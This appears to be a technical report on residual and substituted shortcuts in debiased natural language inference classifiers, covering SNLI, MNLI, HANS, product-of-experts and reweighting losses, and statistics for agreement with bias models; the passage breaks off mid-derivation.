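# Remaining shortcuts in debiased natural language inference models

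## Language inference, dataset shortcuts and how models are debiased

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, makes it false, or leaves the matter open. Researchers use it to test language understanding because doing it properly requires handling features such as negation, quantity, tense and word meaning. Classifiers score highly on the standard NLI datasets, partly by using surface cues. For example, a hypothesis containing "not" is more likely than others to be labeled "contradiction", and a classifier can learn this without comparing the two sentences.

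Such a cue is a shortcut, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the correct answer. The core feature, which does determine the answer, is the relation in meaning between premise and hypothesis. Since about 2019, researchers have developed debiasing methods, which change the training to make a classifier rely less on shortcuts. These methods help, but they do not guarantee that the classifier will use the core feature. It may still rely partly on the old shortcut or start using another one.

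### The task and its datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) uses three labels. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, and contradicts it if the hypothesis must then be false. Otherwise, the pair is neutral. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators an example of each label for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The premise entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true.

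The contradiction label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Without it, "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" would not contradict each other. Bowman and colleagues fixed the scene by using photo captions as premises. About 2,500 crowd workers read a caption, without seeing the photo, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs. For roughly a tenth of them, four more people chose a label, and the majority label became the official one. The hypothesis writer and the four others all agreed on 58% of these pairs, and only about 2% had no majority.

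Captions are usually short and concrete, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the data collection with premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. The training data covers only five of the genres. The "matched" test set uses those same five, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five. Most of the debiasing work described below trains on MNLI. In both corpora, people wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, and this process introduced many of the shortcuts.

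### The known shortcuts

On SNLI and MNLI, classifiers that never see the premise do much better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time, so many examples can be labelled without both sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone and reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on the matched part of MNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the experiment on ten datasets, reached 69.0% on SNLI, and beat the majority guess on six of the ten. The exact figure varies with the classifier. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small pretrained model, ELECTRA-Small,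 scores 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with both sentences. Some of this hypothesis-only accuracy is legitimate, because some hypotheses are implausible in themselves and a reader with knowledge of the world would also guess well, but much of it comes from annotators' habits.

Workers contradict a caption quickly by negating it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. They write entailed hypotheses by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses often add a cause or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the dog example in the SNLI instructions contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and may have primed the workers.

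The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral.

Unlike these cues, word overlap depends on both sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect it. Workers wrote some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. As a result, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of premise words, compared with 0.2% of the others. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) manually examined 100 errors made by a leading MNLI model. They attributed 29 to word overlap, 13 to negation words and 3 to a premise much longer than its hypothesis, and found no obvious cause for 26.

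Reliance is the degree to which a model's predictions depend on a feature, and a correlation in the data does not establish it. Gururangan and colleagues took a first step towards measuring reliance by splitting the test sets according to whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled each example correctly. The best full NLI model they tried scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests reliance but does not prove it, since examples with no telltale word may be harder for other reasons.

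However, the way models are trained gives a general reason to expect them to rely on shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that ordinary training rewards correct labels but doesn't constrain how the model finds them. If the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, or less noisy, the model tends to learn the shortcut.

### HANS, a test on which overlap fails

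Detecting whether a model uses a shortcut requires conflicting examples, which are those on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Aligned examples are those on which it gives the right answer. A challenge set is a test set built around conflicting examples for a particular shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the most widely used challenge set in this literature, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to test whether models rely on three rules of thumb about word overlap.

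| Heuristic | Rule | Pair where the rule works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any sentence made from its words | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
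| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The heuristics are nested, since every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence consists of premise words. McCoy and colleagues kept the test cases separate, so a lexical-overlap example is never also a subsequence example. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates that support it and five that contradict it, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. They also chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, because otherwise a model could reject a hypothesis for being odd.

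HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear for these sentences. A three-label model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment. Half of the examples are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. An overall HANS score of 60% is therefore close to what a model would score using the shortcut alone.

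The four models in the original study behaved almost exactly that way, scoring nearly perfectly on the aligned half and mostly below 10% on the conflicting half. The strongest was BERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on MNLI, but it got none of the pairs right in which subject and object swap places. The training data partly explain this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support the lexical-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could account for them with a second shortcut and keep the first.

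### Building a bias model

Most debiasing methods begin with a bias model, which is designed to rely only on shortcuts, as far as possible. Its predictions then guide the training of the main model, the classifier that the developers keep.

When the shortcut is known, the bias model can be given only the information that the shortcut uses. For hypothesis cues, that is the hypothesis alone. For word overlap, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used a linear classifier with five features: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, what percentage do, and two measures of how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning. The first two features are nearly the same as the HANS heuristics, so a gain on HANS after such training is evidence about the targeted shortcut but little evidence about any other.

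Restricting what a bias model sees never quite isolates the shortcuts. He, Zha and Wang (2019) compared several bias models in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. One that saw only the hypothesis scored 61.8% on SNLI, and one that saw both sentences as unordered bags of words scored 81.2%. Shortcuts don't account for all of that 81.2%, because a bag of words also carries real information about meaning, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

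When the shortcuts are unknown, *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) uses a weak learner, an ordinary model too small to learn much beyond the easy patterns. The weak learner was TinyBERT, with 4 million parameters against 110 million for the main model. Trained on MNLI in the normal way, it reached 67% accuracy on MNLI and 0.4% on the conflicting half of HANS. The team read 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for a pair with high overlap. It had therefore learned the two best-known shortcuts without being given them. It had probably learned others too, since words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to trigger predictions of contradiction.

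Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych get a similar effect in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) by training a full-sized model for several passes on a small random sample. In both versions, anyone who later inspects the main model has no list of what the training targeted.

### Three ways to change the loss

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the main model gives to label $k$, $b_k$ is the bias model's probability for that label, and $y$ is the correct label. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, averaged over the training examples. The three classic debiasing methods each change this loss and drop the bias model after training.

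**Example reweighting** multiplies the loss by one minus the bias model's probability for the correct label:

$$L = -(1-b_y)\,\log p_y$$

An example that the bias model solves with confidence gets little weight in training. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) uses debiased focal loss, which raises the weight to a power to sharpen this effect.

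**Product of experts** multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales them to sum to one, and takes the loss of the combination:

$$L = -\log \frac{p_y\, b_y}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}$$

In the versions by Clark, He, Sanh and their colleagues, training updates only the main model's parameters. On examples the bias model already answers correctly, the main model can add little to the prediction, so it learns little from them.

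In one SNLI example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and the label is contradiction. Suppose that a hypothesis-only bias model, because of the word "not", gives entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and that the main model in mid-training gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The main model's ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.010, 0.015 and 0.450, which sum to 0.475. The combined probability of contradiction is therefore 0.450/0.475 = 0.947, and the loss is 0.05.

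In a conflicting example, one of the actual errors that Naik and colleagues list, the premise is that enthusiasm for a Broadway show is dwindling, and the hypothesis is that audiences are "no longer" enthusiastic. The correct label is entailment, but the word "no" suggests contradiction. If the bias model's probabilities stay the same and the main model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the correct label again gets 0.5 from the main model. The products are 0.025, 0.015 and 0.180, so the combined probability of entailment is only 0.114, and the loss rises to 2.17.

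| Loss on one example | Aligned ("not", contradiction) | Conflicting ("no longer", entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Example reweighting | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Product of experts | 0.05 | 2.17 |

The gradient, which determines how the main model is updated, behaves in the same way. Its size with respect to the main model's raw score on the correct label is one minus the probability inside the logarithm. This is 0.5 in ordinary training. With product of experts, it is 0.05 for the aligned example and 0.89 for the conflicting one. If the bias model gives each label a probability of one third, its probabilities cancel and the loss is the same as in ordinary training.

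Reweighting can only reduce an example's weight, and it depends on the bias model being right about some examples and wrong about others. Clark and colleagues show this weakness with an artificial cue that rules out one wrong label and leaves two candidates. The bias model then gives the correct label a probability of about one half on nearly every example, so the weights are almost equal. With the cue scrambled at test time, reweighting raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.4%, and product of experts raised it to 77.3%.

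Probability theory justifies product of experts if the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label into one factor for the shortcut and one for the rest of the input, divided by the label's base rate, and the main model can learn the second factor. Clark and colleagues concede that this independence assumption is often too strong, and what the main model converges to depends on whether it holds.

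**Confidence regularization** keeps every example at full weight and changes the target instead. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first train a teacher, a model identical in design to the main one, in the ordinary way. They then flatten its probabilities $t_k$ according to how well the bias model does on the example, and train the main model to match the result:

$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_y}}, \qquad L = -\sum_k s_k \log p_k$$

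In the bamboo example, $b_y$ is 0.9. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95, the target for contradiction drops from 0.95 to about 0.42. The main model still learns to rank contradiction first, but with less confidence. In the Broadway example, $b_y$ is 0.05, so if the teacher's probability for the correct label is also 0.95, the target stays close to that.

The names of these methods do not always match what researchers ran. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) describes a form of reweighting that gives an example less weight as the bias model's highest probability rises, whichever label has that probability. This rule would give less weight to the Broadway example, where the bias model is confidently wrong, whereas standard product of experts gives it more.

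### What counts as success

The usual claim is that debiasing raises accuracy on a challenge set and leaves it about level on in-distribution data, meaning test data from the same source as the training data. The early results for BERT trained on MNLI with a word-overlap bias model were as follows.

| Study | Training | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 |
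| | Example reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| | Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| | Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 69.1 |

These methods became standard because they gained six to eight points while losing about one point or none. But the average gains can include large losses on some examples. Sanh and colleagues used a weak learner and product of experts to raise BERT's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the conflicting half of HANS, while its accuracy on the aligned half fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from answering "entailment" less often when the words overlap, rather than from interpreting the sentences better.

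In *UNMASK* (2026), product of experts raises BERT's overall HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8%. On examples that conflict with the heuristic, accuracy rises from 9.5% to 54.3% for lexical overlap but only from 1.4% to 15.3% for subsequences. The lexical-overlap figure also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three training runs.

The methods of 2019 and 2020 now serve mainly as baselines. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) introduces a recent successor, InterpoLL, which keeps the weak learner but uses it only to sort the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Whenever the main model processes an example the weak learner got right, InterpoLL blends that example's internal representation with that of a randomly chosen example that has the same label but that the weak learner got wrong.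 The second example supplies up to half of the mixture. InterpoLL scores 84.6% on MNLI and 75.6% on the out-of-distribution test, compared with 84.9% and 62.4% for ordinary training. Product of experts, which the team reran for comparison, scores 83.8% and 69.7%. The gains are larger than those of earlier methods, but the main evidence is still a pair of accuracies.

A debiased NLI classifier reported with two such figures may still have a residual shortcut, meaning that it still partly uses the targeted one, as the subsequence results suggest for BERT. It may also have a substituted shortcut, a different one that it uses instead or uses more than before. Utama and colleagues raised that possibility in *Mind the Trade-off*, writing that models debiased by the earlier methods "possibly become biased in some other ways". A HANS score cannot settle whether a model has a substituted shortcut,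 because HANS tests only for overlap. If the bias model is still available, the easiest check is bias agreement, the share of examples on which the bias model and the main model give the same label.

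## What disagreement with a biased model shows

How often a model agrees with a biased model is easy to compute but also easy to misinterpret. Mathew trained ELECTRA-Small on SNLI twice, once normally and once with reweighting, and compared both versions with a bias model of the same design that saw only the hypothesis. The normally trained version had 89.3% accuracy and agreed with the bias model on 49.85% of the test examples, while the reweighted version had 89.1% accuracy and agreed on 45.0%. Mathew concludes that debiasing substantially reduced reliance on dataset artifacts with almost no loss of accuracy.

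Sampling error does not explain the difference, since with 9,824 test examples it is about one percentage point either way on each figure. But a model without the shortcut would still agree with the same bias model at a rate well above zero, and judging whether 45.0% is a good result requires knowing that rate.

### The possible range of agreement

A perfect classifier agrees with the bias model exactly when the bias model is right, so its agreement rate equals the bias model's accuracy, $b$. If the main model's agreement rate is below $b$, it must be wrong on some examples that the bias model gets right, so reducing agreement below $b$ is not a further improvement.

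For a main model with accuracy $a$, let $r$ be the share of examples that both models label correctly and $s$ the share on which both give the same wrong label. Agreement is then $A = r + s$. The share that at least one model gets right is $a + b - r$, which cannot exceed 1, so $r$ is at least $a + b - 1$. Agreement is lowest when $r$ takes this value and the two models never make the same mistake. It is highest when the more accurate model is right wherever the other is, and repeats the other's label whenever it is wrong itself. This gives

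$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

Two models with unrelated errors also agree sometimes by chance. Both are right on a share $ab$ of the examples and both wrong on a share $(1-a)(1-b)$. With $K$ labels, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, they pick the same wrong label one time in $K-1$:

$$A_0 = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{K-1}.$$

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline to compare language models on multiple-choice questions. The baseline is approximate for NLI, because a model may prefer one wrong label to the other.

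With Mathew's accuracies, and 45.8% for the bias model, the values are as follows.

| Agreement with the bias model (%) | Ordinary training | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 35.1 | 34.9 |
| If errors were independent | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Perfect classifier | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Reported by Mathew | 49.85 | 45.0 |
| Highest possible | 56.5 | 56.7 |

### What Mathew's figures establish

Mathew gives the bias model's accuracy as 45.8% in the table of results but as 57.7% in the text. This report uses 45.8% because the higher figure is inconsistent with the reported 45.0% agreement between the bias model and the main model. If the bias model were right on 57.7% of the examples and the main model on 89.1%, they would have to agree on at least 46.8%. So the 57.7% must come from different examples or a different bias model, or be a mistake.

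Even 45.8% is surprisingly low, since earlier hypothesis-only classifiers all exceeded 60% on SNLI. Mathew's bias model had apparently learned only some of the hypothesis cues, so disagreement with it is weak evidence about the others.

The ordinary model and the biased model gave the same label on 49.85% of the examples. They can both be right on at most 45.8%, so they gave the same wrong label on at least 4.05%. That is at least 38% of the ordinary model's errors, close to the 38.6% that Mathew attributes to artifacts.

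There is also an upper limit on shared errors. The share of examples that both models get wrong is $1 - a - b + r$, and $s$ cannot exceed it. Substituting $r = A - s$ gives

$$s \le \frac{1 - a - b + A}{2}.$$

The ordinary model therefore gives the same wrong label as the bias model on between 4.05% and 7.4% of the test set, and the reweighted model does so on between zero and 5.05%. These ranges overlap, so reweighting may not have reduced the shared errors at all. Agreement could instead have fallen because the reweighted model started to fail on examples that the bias model gets right. Debiasing can cause such failures, as the drop on the aligned half of HANS in the experiment by Sanh and colleagues showed. Counting the shared wrong labels would show whether reweighting reduced them.

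Mathew's other evidence is weak. On 150 test examples that contain a negation word and have high overlap, the reweighted model scored 82.7% against 78.9%, a difference of about six examples. The method weights each example by one over the bias model's confidence raised to the power $\lambda = 1.5$. According to the abstract, an ablation found this value, but the plotted ablation is a simulation. The reported weights also do not fit the formula. With three labels, the bias model's confidence lies between one third and one, so the largest weight can be at most about 5.2 times the smallest, but the reported weights range from 0.27 to 2.74, a factor of about ten.

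The bounds can also be used to quickly check other published figures. *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same quantity under the name "normal-bias agreement". For one MNLI test set, it gives accuracies of 88.3% and 59.8% and agreement of 32.5%, but those accuracies require agreement of at least 48.1%. For SNLI, the reported agreement of 70.0% is possible with the accuracies of 90.6% and 71.6%, but the reported share of examples that both models answer correctly is too low to be possible.

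Raw agreement with a bias model is also not comparable between studies, because it depends on how accurate the bias model is. On SNLI, a perfect classifier would agree with the bias model of Saxon and colleagues on 71.6% of the examples and with Mathew's on 45.8%.

### A shortcut model can disagree more than a perfect one

Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels, entailment and non-entailment, and two shortcuts, the wording of the hypothesis and word overlap. Each shortcut points to the correct label 80% of the time. They are independent given the label, so overlap is no more likely to be wrong when wording is wrong. Out of 100 examples, both shortcuts are then right on 64, only wording is right on 16, only overlap on 16, and neither on 4.

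The bias model uses wording alone. Suppose debiasing against it produces a main model that uses overlap alone, and not the sentences' meaning. The two models agree on the 64 examples where both are right. They also agree on the 4 where both are wrong, because there are only two labels.

| What the main model uses | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with the wording model (%) | Accuracy where wording misleads (%) |
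|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Overlap | 80 | 68 | 80 |
| The core feature, perfectly | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Wording, with every answer reversed | 20 | 0 | 100 |

The overlap model looks more debiased than the perfect one when judged by agreement with the biased model. A challenge set where wording misleads does not expose its shortcut either, because the model scores 80% there, as it does elsewhere. It would score zero on examples where overlap misleads, but a developer thinking only about wording would have no reason to collect them.

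The overlap model agrees with the wording model more often if their shortcuts tend to mislead on the same examples. Agreement reaches 80% when both shortcuts are right on 70 of the 100 examples, and it rises further if both are right on more. A model that has substituted one shortcut for another can therefore agree with the wording model less than, as much as, or more than a perfect classifier does.

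In this example, ordinary accuracy distinguishes the overlap model, which scores 80%, from the perfect model, which scores 100%. Real comparisons are harder because nobody has a perfect model, and a classifier that combines some understanding with some use of overlap can be as accurate as one that relies on imperfect understanding alone.

### Counting repeated errors

A better statistic is the share of the bias model's errors on which the main model gives the same wrong label, $s/(1-b)$. This leaves out the examples that the bias model gets right, where the main model should agree with it. The share is zero for a perfect classifier and $(1-a)/(K-1)$ for a model with independent, evenly spread errors.

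In Mathew's experiment, the ordinary model repeated between 7.5% and 13.6% of the bias model's errors. If the two models' errors were independent, the expected rate would be 5.4%, so they shared more errors than chance would explain. The reweighted model repeated between zero and 9.3%, with an expected rate of again about 5.4%, so its overlap with the bias model could be above or below chance.

Repeated errors are not always due to a shortcut. Some SNLI examples have doubtful labels, and if the official label is wrong, two models can both answer correctly and still count as sharing an error. Almost any model is also likely to give certain wrong answers.

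Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for such tempting answers. They compared 38 language models in pairs on ten benchmarks and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. To set the chance level for a pair, they measured how often the wrong answers of the other 36 models coincided on each question. The same correction would work for NLI only if the comparison models did not use the shortcut. Otherwise the chance level would include the shortcut's effect, and the correction would remove it from the result.

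### Correcting agreement for chance

The standard chance-corrected measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing image classifiers with people. It first reduces every answer to right or wrong. If $c$ is the share of examples on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_0 = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ is the share expected from independent models, then

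$$\kappa = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

A value of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same examples, 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency on images that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. They tested CORnet-S, a network that its developers had presented as the best current model of primate vision. Its error consistency was 0.07 with people and 0.71 with ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier. People had an error consistency of 0.33 with each other. The measure can thus reveal a strategy shared by models with very different designs.

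Error consistency is less useful for showing that a model is free of shortcuts. According to Geirhos and colleagues, similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy, much as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps. A value near zero suggests only that the main model's strategy differs from the bias model's. In the two-shortcut example, $\kappa$ is zero for the overlap model because its errors are independent of the wording model's. It is also zero for the perfect model, and Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that it always is when exactly one of the two models is perfect. Correcting for chance therefore stops the overlap model from looking better than the perfect one, but $\kappa$ still cannot distinguish them.

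Unequal accuracies also limit how high $\kappa$ can be. With accuracies of 89.3% and 45.8%, its maximum is 0.18, so a value of 0.15 would be close to the strongest possible association rather than a weak one.

Error consistency also counts two different wrong labels as agreement. Goel and colleagues fix this by comparing the labels, or the probabilities that the models assign to them. With labels only, their measure is $(A - A_0)/(1 - A_0)$. For Mathew's models it falls from 0.11 to 0.02, with a possible maximum of about 0.23 and a sampling error of roughly 0.02. On the most favourable reading, reweighting removed about four fifths of the agreement beyond chance, but a model that had switched to an unrelated shortcut would also score near zero.

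Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test examples so that the reference model is right on exactly half of them. In that case, $\kappa$ can be read as the share of the reference model's successes and failures that the other model copies. For a bias model, this means using equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples. The expected overlap $c_0$ is then one half, and the formula reduces to

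$$\kappa = \text{accuracy on aligned examples} - \text{accuracy on conflicting examples}.$$

HANS already has this balance if the reference is a rule that always answers "entailment", since that rule is right on half the examples and wrong on the other half, the conflicting examples. In the experiment by Sanh and colleagues, BERT's accuracy gap between the two halves gives a $\kappa$ of 0.71 before debiasing and 0.25 after it. A residual shortcut would produce the gap that remains after debiasing, but the conflicting examples may also be harder for other reasons.

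Small test sets make all these values unreliable. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw many random samples from the test set, with replacement, each the same size as the original, and recompute $\kappa$ on each one. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 examples, so a challenge set of that size could not reliably rank two debiased models whose values differ by 0.1.

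### What a fall in agreement supports

If the bias model and the test examples stay the same, a fall in agreement means that the main model's labels changed on at least that share of examples, which was 4.85% in Mathew's case. If the rate of repeated errors also falls towards its chance level, that is good evidence that the main model follows the bias model's rule less often where the rule fails. This evidence covers only the part of the targeted shortcut that the bias model learned.

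Agreement with a biased model doesn't identify what the main model uses instead of the old shortcut. It also doesn't settle whether the main model still uses that shortcut, because two models can give the same label for different reasons. Saxon and colleagues make this point about their own measure, so they also compared which words each model's output was most sensitive to. That comparison doesn't depend on labels alone, but it requires access to the model's gradients.

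### Training models to differ

Some methods make difference from another model an explicit goal of training. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a whole collection of classifiers on the same data and penalise every pair that responds to the same features. They measure this with gradients, which describe how a classifier's top score changes when its input changes slightly. With $R_i$ as the ordinary training loss of classifier $g_i$ and $h_k$ as the features of training example $k$, the collection minimises

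$$\sum_i R_i + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k) \cdot \nabla g_j(h_k).$$

The second term is large when the gradients of two classifiers point the same way.

They tested the method on images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object such as a car. In training, every block predicted the label. Thirty-two ordinary networks with different random starting points all used only the digit, so they scored about 50%, no better than guessing, when only another block predicted the label. Among 96 networks trained with the penalty, the best scores were 84.7% using the house number, 71.7% using the clothing and 61.7% using the object.

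The method finds alternatives that ordinary training misses, but it cannot identify the right one. All four blocks fit the training labels, and the data do not determine which is the intended subject. Teney and colleagues make the same point about photographs in which each activity appears in a typical place, such as climbing on rock. The same photographs and labels could define a task of recognising places. They report results for the best model on the assumption that someone selects it using test performance, and they say explicitly that this choice needs information from outside the training distribution.

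Other methods compare models' predictions instead of their gradients. *Agree to Disagree*, a 2022 paper, presents D-BAT, which trains models to fit the labelled data while disagreeing on a separate, unlabelled set. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe a flaw in pure disagreement in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. A two-label classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every example but use the same features, as in the last row of the table above. Their method, DivDis, therefore makes the predictions of two classifiers statistically independent on the unlabelled set. If the two labels are equally common, the classifiers then agree on half of the examples.

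Whether either target leads to the right classifier depends on the unlabelled data. A perfect classifier agrees with a shortcut exactly as often as the shortcut is right, so a method that aims for a fixed level of agreement can find it only where the shortcut has that accuracy. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove this for a simple two-dimensional task:

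| How often the shortcut is right on the unlabelled data | D-BAT finds | DivDis finds |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The correct classifier | A mixture of the correct rule and the shortcut |
| Half the time | The shortcut with its answers reversed | The correct classifier |

These results are for a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after another, as D-BAT does. In experiments that paired digits with photographs, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data moved away from the condition in which a method works best. A developer using such a method on NLI would need unlabelled sentence pairs on which the shortcut has roughly the required accuracy, and some knowledge of the shortcut to find them.

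After training, someone still has to choose among the candidate classifiers. Lee and colleagues get correct labels for the examples on which the candidates differ most, usually 16, and keep the candidate that is most accurate on them. Their experiments include a version of MNLI in which a spurious attribute perfectly predicts the label in training, so accuracy on similar data cannot distinguish a classifier that uses the attribute from one that does the task. Teney and colleagues list other sources of information for making the choice: a small labelled set from a different distribution, counterfactual examples, or an expert who inspects what each model responds to.

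Any of these selection methods can work only if the collection contains a good candidate. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from training more than two classifiers, but replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points. If every candidate uses some shortcut, selection with labels can find the least bad one, but no selection method can produce a classifier that uses the core feature.

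## Why removing one shortcut can leave or expose another

Agreement figures cannot be used to identify the features a main model uses, but the training loss suggests which ones to expect. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, product of experts training produces a classifier that lacks only what the bias model learned. The classifier keeps every other predictive feature, including shortcuts that nobody listed. Removing one shortcut can also make a model fail on examples it used to get right, if that shortcut had been compensating for another.

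### What product of experts aims at

Let $P(k\mid x)$ be the true probability of label $k$ among examples with input $x$. Average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Product of experts applies this loss to the rescaled product of the main model's probabilities $p_k$ and the bias model's probabilities $b_k$. At the optimum, that product equals $P(k\mid x)$, so

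$$p_k \;\propto\; \frac{P(k\mid x)}{b_k}.$$

The main model learns the true probabilities divided by the bias model's, whatever the bias model contains.

Suppose the input has three parts: the core feature $c$, a shortcut $s_1$ that the bias model sees, and a shortcut $s_2$ that it does not see. Suppose also that the three are independent given the label, so that among contradictions, for instance, negation words are equally common whether or not the two sentences share many words. Bayes' rule then gives

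$$P(k\mid x) \;\propto\; P(k)\,P(c\mid k)\,P(s_1\mid k)\,P(s_2\mid k).$$

A well-trained bias model gives $b_k = P(k\mid s_1)$, which is proportional to $P(k)\,P(s_1\mid k)$. Dividing by it leaves

$$p_k \;\propto\; P(c\mid k)\,P(s_2\mid k).$$

The first shortcut is gone, but the second remains at full strength. The label's base rate $P(k)$ also cancels, which makes no difference on MNLI because its labels are about equally common. A main model trained against a hypothesis-only bias model would therefore still use word overlap, which depends on both sentences.

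The derivation by Clark et al. has the same form but divides the input into the shortcut and everything else, so any second shortcut is part of everything else. He et al. instead separate the biased features from those whose relation to the label stays the same in new data. The optimal model would then use no shortcuts, but only if the bias model captured all the biased features, and they warn that it may not.

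When there are several known shortcuts, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train one bias model for each and multiply all their probabilities with the main model's. Under independence, this divides out one factor per bias model, but the factor for any shortcut without a bias model remains.

### When the bias model misjudges the shortcut

With two labels, the calculation is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities. Division then becomes subtraction, so the main model's target is the log-odds given the whole input minus the bias model's log-odds. A shortcut that points to the correct label 90% of the time adds $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ to the log-odds of the label it points to, and the bias model's log-odds must include exactly that amount to cancel it.

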